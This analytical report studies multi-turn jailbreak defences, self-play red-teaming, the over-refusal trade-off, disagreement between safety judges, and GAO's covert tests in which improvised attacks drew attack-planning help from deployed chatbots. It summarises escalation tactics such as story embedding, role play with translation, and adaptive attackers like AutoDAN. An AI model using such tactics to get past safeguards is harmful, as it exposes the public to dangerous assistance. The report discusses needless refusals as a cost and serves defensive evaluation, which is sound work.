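Percentages on two different tests are hard to weigh against each other, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a chat service handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are multi-turn attacks and 10,000 are harmless but borderline. These proportions are assumptions. Take the judge-rewarded Llama model, and use XSTest as the refusal rate for the borderline conversations:

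- Attacks that end safely rise from 599 to 929, so the training stops 330 more.
- Needless refusals rise from 1,000 to 2,160, so 1,160 more harmless users get turned away.

That is about 3.5 extra needless refusals for each extra attack stopped. Given sampling error in XSTest alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.4.

In general, let $A$ be the number of attacks, $B$ the number of borderline harmless conversations, $\Delta s$ the rise in the safe rate and $\Delta o$ the rise in over-refusal. The number of needless refusals per attack stopped is then

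$$\frac{B\,\Delta o}{A\,\Delta s}=\frac{B}{A}\times\frac{0.116}{0.330}\approx 0.35\,\frac{B}{A}$$

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | More attacks stopped | More harmless users refused | Refusals per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 1,160 | 3.5 |
| XSB gives the borderline refusal rate | 330 | 2,000 | 6.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 judges the attacks | 190 | 1,160 | 6.1 |
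| 100 attacks instead of 1,000 | 33 | 1,160 | 35 |
| 100,000 borderline conversations | 330 | 11,600 | 35 |
| Each attacker makes five tries | 615 | 1,160 | 1.9 |
| Each borderline user sends five such messages | 330 | 2,940 | 8.9 |
| Refusals in ordinary conversations rise by 0.1 points | 330 | 2,150 | 6.5 |

The choice of judge matters because GPT-5-mini, which was used for the main results, rated the original model much less safe than Llama Guard 3 did. Llama's average safe rate over the same five tests rose by 19.0 points under Llama Guard 3, from 77.9% to 96.9%.

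The row with five tries assumes that the tries are independent and counts an attacker as stopped only if all five fail. On that basis, 92% of attackers would succeed against the untrained model and 31% against the trained one. Training helps little against very persistent attackers, since about 97% would get through the trained model with 50 independent tries.

The last row may be the most important because the example has 989,000 ordinary conversations. Even a tiny increase in refusals among them would matter as much as a large increase among the borderline ones. XSTest and XSB can't detect such an increase because they contain only prompts that look harmful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* found that training on attacks alone made models refuse plain harmless prompts, but half of ShallowDefend's training is harmless dialogues, which should prevent most of that.

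Whether 3.5 needless refusals are too many depends on what the attackers want. Thousands might be justified to stop an attack that would have produced a working weapon, while even one may be too many to prevent an insulting poem. The models in this comparison apply the same level of caution to every topic. A developer could reduce the total number of needless refusals by training for robustness mainly where the harm is severe.

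### Refusals late in a harmless conversation

The example treats a harmless conversation as one message, as XSTest does, but a longer conversation about a sensitive subject gives the model more chances to refuse. If a nurse asks five borderline questions about overdoses, and the model refuses each independently at its XSTest rate, the training raises the chance of at least one refusal from 41% to 70%.

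The real risk could be larger or smaller, because a model's caution may change as the conversation goes on. Training on attacks that begin innocently might make a model more likely to refuse in any long conversation on a sensitive subject, while ten turns of sensible medical questions might make it less likely to refuse. Neither XSTest nor XSB can show which of these happens. MT-Bench does use conversations, but its ordinary questions give a model little reason to refuse.

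MS-XSB, the multi-turn set from Yuan and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure this. Each scenario sets up a context, such as a magical world or a German lesson, that makes its prompts harmless. The researchers rated the replies by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20 turns, which implies an average of about 51% over turns 6 to 20. The weakest of the four models, Qwen2-VL-7B, fell from just under 40% to 27%.

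Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating errors. When a reply departs from what the scenario calls for, later replies build on that error, and refusals become more common.

Another possible explanation is that the model's context no longer includes the scenario that made the prompts harmless. The model receives the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, it receives only the newest prompt and up to four of its own most recent replies, so at turn 20 its context contains its replies from turns 16 to 19 but not the scenario. In the German lesson, for example, the model is asked to translate a question about buying weapons on the dark web. Without the instruction to translate, refusing the question may be correct. Four earlier translations would strongly suggest that the task is to translate, but a single refusal among those replies would weaken that hint.

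Removing the context altogether generally lowered compliance further, which fits this explanation. For DeepSeek-Coder, the rate of full refusals rose by more than 40 percentage points in some cases. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the many technical prompts in the set, which the model answers more willingly when the technical setting is visible. The results show that models need the context to recognize a harmless request, but not that a long harmless conversation makes a model more likely to refuse when it can still see the whole conversation, as a chat assistant normally can.

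None of these four models was trained specifically against multi-turn attacks either. Ma and colleagues tested their trained models on XSB but not on MS-XSB, so over-refusal late in a conversation, the kind their training would be most likely to cause, remains unmeasured. The harmless dialogues that Shen and colleagues built for TurnGate could be used to measure it. Running a model on them before and after robustness training, with the full history visible, would show whether it refuses more at turn 8 than when the same question opens the conversation.

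### Deployed models

The comparison by Ma and colleagues covers two open models with 8 billion parameters. A Stanford database of test results covering 81 models lists XSTest, the test by Röttger and colleagues, as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes well between the best models. It still distinguishes between small models after heavy safety training, and their refusal rates in the table range from 8.4% to 38.4%.

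Newer tests are designed to measure robustness and over-refusal together. On 1 December 2026, *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench, with a new one that applies common adversarial techniques. For each type of harm, it uses both harmful requests and harmless counterparts. The final score is a mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals.

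A single score of this kind makes models easy to rank, but it can hide the trade-off, so the two underlying rates are more informative. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 98%, even though the first would refuse ten times as many harmless requests. A model that refused everything would still score 66.7.

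Artificial Analysis also limits this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That makes the correct answer to a harmful request clear, but it excludes most dual-use requests, where over-refusal is hardest to avoid, so a model could score well and still refuse a legitimate request like the pharmacist's.

The test conditions also differ between models. To reproduce what a motivated attacker would face, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. If a developer's service includes a monitor separate from the model, the monitor's false alarms count against the model. A company that deploys an open model with a classifier can expect more over-refusal than the index shows.

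Other published results for deployed models measure only resistance to attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often single-turn and multi-turn attacks obtain help with chemical weapons in one attempt. In November 2026 the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A model that refused every question about chemistry would score 0%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lower rate could reflect better judgment, more caution or both.

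Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6, trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9% of a difficult class of prompt injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. But they too give no figure for over-refusal, in either the main text or the appendices. The reward for completing the original task should limit over-refusal for users whose agents read untrusted web pages, but it protects people less when they ask a sensitive question in a chat.

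## Whether the gains carry over to new escalation strategies

A safety test is most informative when it uses a strategy that training left out, because real attackers can invent new ones. Models trained on one kind of collected attack were much less protected against other kinds. Supporters of self-play hope that an attacker that learns during training will keep inventing strategies, so that the defender has practised against most of them before a real attacker tries them.

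### Attackers that settle on one tactic

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker to vary its tactics only if doing so makes it more successful. Suppose three tactics succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time against a fixed defender. The attacker drifts toward using the 60% tactic every time. If the defender is learning too, it soon gets enough practice to cut that tactic's success rate to, say, 20%, and the attacker does better by switching to the 50% tactic.

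Liu and colleagues compared about 250 attacks from a self-play attacker with a similar number from one trained against a fixed defender. They used GPT-4o to classify each attack's main tactic from a published list of 35, based on how the attack had changed the original request. The attacker trained against a fixed defender embedded the request in a detailed story in 214 of 248 attacks (86.3%), while no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the self-play attacks. The share of the fixed-defender attacker's rewrites that kept the original request's harmful or harmless label, as its task required, also fell to about 60%.

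Wallace and colleagues saw similar narrowing when they developed GPT-Red. When only the attacker was training, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and worse against held-out defenders. The attacker also narrowed in self-play, where the defender was learning too, until it faced several different defenders.

This result is in tension with Self-RedTeam, where one learning defender seemed to be enough. A much stronger attacker may find a class of attack with so many variations that a single defender can't learn to resist them all, so training does little to push the attacker toward other classes. The two teams also assessed diversity differently. Wallace and colleagues read the attacks and checked whether those that beat one defender also beat others, while Liu and colleagues calculated several diversity measures.

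### What the diversity measures count

Liu and colleagues' simplest measure of attack diversity, Self-BLEU, counts how many short runs of words the attacks share. Another converts each attack into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how similar the vectors are. By that measure, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those from the attacker that faced a fixed defender.

To measure the variety of tactics, they used entropy. If a share $p_i$ of the attacks uses tactic $i$, the entropy is

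$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of tactics. An attacker that uses four tactics equally often has an entropy of 2 and an effective number of 4. If it uses one of the four far more than the rest, the effective number is closer to 1.

| Measure | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

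The difference is smaller for harmless requests that the attacker had to make look suspicious. For these requests, the entropies were 1.71 and 2.29, or about 3.3 and 4.9 effective tactics.

Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. The untrained model's perplexity was 8.62 on its own attacks and 24.74 on the final self-play attacker's. They take the increase as evidence of new strategies. It shows that training changed the attacks, but awkward or garbled writing would also raise perplexity.

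### Why variety doesn't prove coverage

A varied attacker can still miss most of the possible strategies. In self-play, five tactics accounted for 99.2% of the attacks, and the other 30 tactics on the list made up the rest. The list comes from attacks people had already tried on chatbots, and GPT-4o had to choose its labels from that list, so it would have given a new tactic the closest existing label.

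Entropy also depends more on how evenly an attacker uses its tactics than on how many it uses. An attacker that uses five tactics equally often has an effective number of 5. One that uses a single tactic 86% of the time and 14 others 1% of the time each has an effective number of about 2.2, although it uses three times as many tactics.

Even the gain in diversity depends on the baseline. Compared with the untrained attacker, self-play increased the diversity of meaning by only 4.1%, from 0.832 to 0.866. Much of the variety existed before training, and self-play seems to have preserved it more than added to it.

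More varied attacks didn't reliably lead to a more robust defender, either. Liu and colleagues found that self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks. But when they left out the added fine-tuning, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded less often against the defender without hidden reasoning on three of their five models. Two of these were Llama models that also refused about half of the harmless prompts resembling attacks, so part of their resistance was probably general caution. General caution is a weaker explanation for the third, Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 89.2% of those prompts.

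Wen and colleagues argue that an attacker's ability should be measured by how often its attacks work, not by how diverse they are. They ran attackers from different stages of MAGIC's training against defenders from different stages, using 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender adapted quickly, and further progress by the attacker became increasingly difficult. They describe this as the game approaching an equilibrium. It could equally mean that this attacker had stopped finding new strategies, since every attacker in the comparison came from the same training run.

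They also report that the attacker invented new strategies by combining old ones, such as role play with translation. This may well help it find weaknesses, but role play was already one of the styles in its warm-up data, so these combinations are weaker evidence that it would find an approach unlike anything it had seen.

### New single-message attackers

An independent attacker gives better evidence because the defender had no chance to learn its patterns. Wen and colleagues tested five such attackers on HarmBench, with GPT-4o as judge. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used TAP, which searches a tree of possible rewrites; AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to create new prompts from successful ones; and AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers strategies and saves them for reuse. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. SmoothLLM is a training-free defence that randomly changes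 characters in a prompt.

| Attacker | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 62.2 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 54.7 |

Both trained models resisted all five attackers better than the original did, so the gains carry over to some extent. By contrast, SmoothLLM more than halved GCG's success rate, because GCG depends on exact strings of characters, but AutoDAN succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than without it.

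MAGIC's improvement varies a lot by attack, however. It cut GCG's success rate by 74%, but it cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up its own strategies, by only 27%. We would expect this gap if the defender had learned to recognize certain strategies better than it recognized harm. AutoDAN-Turbo did worse against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model with no such training, than against MAGIC's defender, succeeding only 35.0% of the time.

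### Conversations after single-message training

X-Teaming is a harder test for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC because it attacks over several turns and neither method trained on conversations. Liu and colleagues ran it on 50 HarmBench goals, with ten plans per goal and three turns per plan, and counted a goal as achieved if any plan worked. The last two columns show the success rate per plan that would produce these results if the ten plans were independent.

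| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | Original, per plan | Self-RedTeam, per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 62% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 80% | 19% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 66% | 13% | 10% |

With 50 goals, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points. The improvement on the 3-billion-parameter model is clearly larger than that, but the improvements on the other two models were four and five goals and could be chance. Together, the three results suggest a real improvement, a drop from 126 of 150 goals to 104.

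The results only partly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that self-play teaches robust defensive patterns that don't depend on the format of the attack. Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate by 47% on average across the three models and AutoDAN's by 30%, but X-Teaming's by only 17%. The X-Teaming test was also easier than the standard version because it allowed three turns instead of seven.

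Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming on Qwen2.5-7B and reported both the share of goals achieved by at least one of ten strategies and the share of all attack prompts that succeeded.

| Model | Any of ten strategies | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 50.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 89.9% | 50.4% |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 43.0% |

These improvements are modest next to MAGIC's results on single-message attacks, where it cut the success rate on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%. The number of tries explains only a little of the difference. An attack that works 2.3% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 21% of the time, far below 85.4%. Even among individual prompts, 43.0% succeeded.

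Other differences must therefore matter more. X-Teaming adapts to the model's replies and hides its purpose across several messages, whereas WildGuardTest uses fixed prompts. The judge may also matter, since Qwen3Guard scored the responses to WildGuardTest and also supplied MAGIC's training reward.

MAGIC's improvement against X-Teaming came mainly from resisting more goals entirely, about 15% compared with 5% for the original model. If every prompt had an independent 43.0% chance of success, ten tries would succeed on 99.6% of goals, but the attack succeeded on only 85.4%, so some goals were much harder to achieve than others. MAGIC remained nearly as easy to break on the goals it didn't resist entirely. If each goal had the same number of prompts, then on goals where the attacker succeeded at least once, about 50% of prompts worked against MAGIC, compared with 53% against the original model.

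For Self-RedTeam, the share of successful prompts fell only from 50.7% to 50.4%. In both the developers' own test and this independent one, its gains against single messages mostly failed to carry over to conversations on this model.

### Attacks written by people

ShallowDefend did train on conversations, so its gains might carry over better. Ma and colleagues tested it on new requests from AdvBench and HarmBench using the five attack families from training, and on three collections that supplied no training conversations. The three collections were MultiBreak, a large benchmark of multi-turn attacks; CoSafe, where later messages refer back to earlier ones; and MHJ, a set of attacks by human red teamers. The table gives safe rates in percent, as rated by GPT-5-mini. "Rule" and "judge" are the two training rewards.

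| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama, rule | Llama, judge | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3, rule | Qwen3, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, familiar attacks | 54.5 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 49.2 | 97.1 | 90.1 |
| HarmBench, familiar attacks | 62.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 52.5 | 97.6 | 93.6 |
| MultiBreak | 59.8 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 23.8 | 97.6 | 92.8 |
| CoSafe | 84.9 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 82.6 | 99.3 | 98.4 |
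| MHJ | 38.0 | 58.5 | 71.1 | 22.3 | 75.2 | 63.1 |

The gains carried over almost fully to MultiBreak and CoSafe. However, MultiBreak may not be very different from the training data, because it shares several authors with ShallowDefend and with SEMA, one of the five training families.

The human-written attacks were much harder to resist. All four trained models resisted them better than the original models did, but they stayed safe in only 58.5% to 75.2% of conversations. The Llama model trained with the rule-based reward still gave harmful help in 223 of the 537 conversations.

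That model's advantage over simpler training also nearly disappeared. On the familiar attacks, it was 29 points safer on AdvBench and 20 points safer on HarmBench than a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On MHJ, it led by 3.4 points (58.5% against 55.1%), which is within the margin of error. On Qwen3-8B, MTSA reached 70.9%, close to the rule-based model's 75.2% and above the judge-based model's 63.1%. The results on MHJ are hard to see in an average over all five tests, because the other four are close to saturated.

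MHJ includes some tactics that the models were trained against, although Ma and colleagues describe it as a test of unseen attack mechanisms. They credit two of their five training families to the paper by Li and colleagues that introduced MHJ. Training had included automated versions of some of the red teamers' tactics, yet the models still failed on a quarter or more of the real conversations. This makes the result more worrying, because it suggests that people can vary a familiar tactic enough to get around the training. MHJ is also harder than a random sample of human attempts, because it contains only attacks that had already succeeded against some defence.

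All of these tests replayed fixed scripts, so they don't show how ShallowDefend would do against a live attacker who can adapt to refusals. Such an attacker would probably succeed more often than the replays, although they wouldn't start with a conversation that had already worked on another model. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and others that Wallace and colleagues cite, reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

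### Judges disagree about the same replies

The exact safe rates also depend on who does the judging. Ma and colleagues scored the same MHJ conversations with five more judges:

| Judge | Llama, original | Llama, rule | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.0 | 58.5 | 22.3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.5 | 69.3 | 38.2 | 82.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 50.9 | 74.6 | 39.7 | 82.5 |
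| Llama Guard 3 | 60.3 | 77.8 | 53.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 47.3 | 69.6 | 44.3 | 78.8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 49.0 | 73.0 | 42.8 | 84.0 |

The improvement was large under every judge. Its size was fairly stable on Llama, at 17.5 to 24.0 points, but ranged from 34.5 to 52.9 points on Qwen3-8B. The safe rates themselves are less reliable. Llama Guard 3 gave the original Llama model a safe rate of 60.3%, slightly higher than the 58.5% GPT-5-mini gave the trained one, so comparing scores from papers that use different judges could make a good defence look useless.

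The disagreement on CoSafe is even larger. StrongREJECT rated 42.4% of the original Llama model's replies as safe, while Llama Guard 3 rated 97.4% as safe. After training with the rule, the figures rose to 73.6% and 100%. A developer who used only Llama Guard 3 would conclude that the original model had little trouble with CoSafe.

Judges can also label similar numbers of replies harmful but disagree about which ones. For example, if two judges each labeled 20% of replies harmful and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree about 16% of all replies, and each would label as harmless 40% of the replies the other labeled harmful. Ma and colleagues found moderate correlations among their judges and warn against treating any single judge's attack success rate as the truth.

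Results from several judges support the main comparison for the rule-based reward on Qwen3-8B. It ranked first or second on all five tests under all five extra judges. But its average lead over the best rival on MHJ was only 2.6 points, and under Qwen3Guard, MTSA was ahead, 81.8% to 78.8%. The judge-based version on the same model was less consistent and placed third or fourth on MHJ under every extra judge.

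### Held-out attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, and chose the held-out attacks more carefully. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's prompt injections by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs programs.

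Across these held-out attacks, datasets and areas, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attempts, and 89% in the best case. This is good evidence that robustness can carry over to harder attacks and new settings, but that robustness is far from complete. Grading mistakes and ambiguous tasks may account for some of the failures.

GPT-5.6 did better on two other tests. After the researchers corrected a grading error, it resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 public competition. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the same kind of scenario and could try out drafts first, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. But the competition attacks were older ones replayed, much like MHJ, and GPT-Red had supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. A different attacker of similar strength would be a better test. Also, at a 4% success rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about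 a third of the time.

These results apply only partly to refusals, because a model can often recognize a prompt injection by its source. A model that learns to ignore instructions from web pages and tool results can resist a new attack without understanding what is new about it. It also has a clear alternative, finishing the user's original task. A new escalation strategy, by contrast, changes the evidence the model must use to infer the user's purpose.

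GPT-5.6's results therefore make it more plausible that large-scale training against varied attackers can produce robustness that carries over. But we can't infer from them how well GPT-5.6 would refuse in long adversarial conversations, which GPT-Red has practised less.

### Covert tests of deployed chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested deployed chatbots with live human attackers in spring 2026. GAO concluded in its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, that common AI platforms could help create viable attack plans. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the most widely used platforms and randomly assigned two to a scenario about mass casualties and two to one about economic harm. Brinsa reports that they posed as ordinary people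 with limited knowledge of AI.

The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then chose each message based on what the chatbot had said and used common ways around safeguards. In under 12 hours on each platform, they obtained information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack.

GAO tested scripted and adaptive attacks on the same products. None of the prewritten prompts worked, and the investigators succeeded only after they began to improvise. The companies may have trained their models on prompts similar to the prewritten ones, in which case the resulting robustness didn't carry over to improvised attacks, but the tests can't confirm that. The investigators also had more time and more messages when they improvised, so persistence may explain some of their success.

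GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out plans made with the information, not that an attack would succeed. The investigators consulted outside experts and checked some of the details themselves, but safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. GAO also didn't disclose which result belonged to which company, so readers can't use the report to rank them. Four tests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and four successes would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 40%. The companies have changed their products since the spring.

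The safeguards refused some requests and removed some content during the tests, and one company suspended the investigators' account after testing. Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and found three that fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99% of the replies were acceptable, yet the conversation as a whole gave the investigators what GAO considered enough to plan an attack. Both findings can be right if most of the useful information came from replies that were acceptable on their own, or if the three bad replies gave the investigators all they needed.
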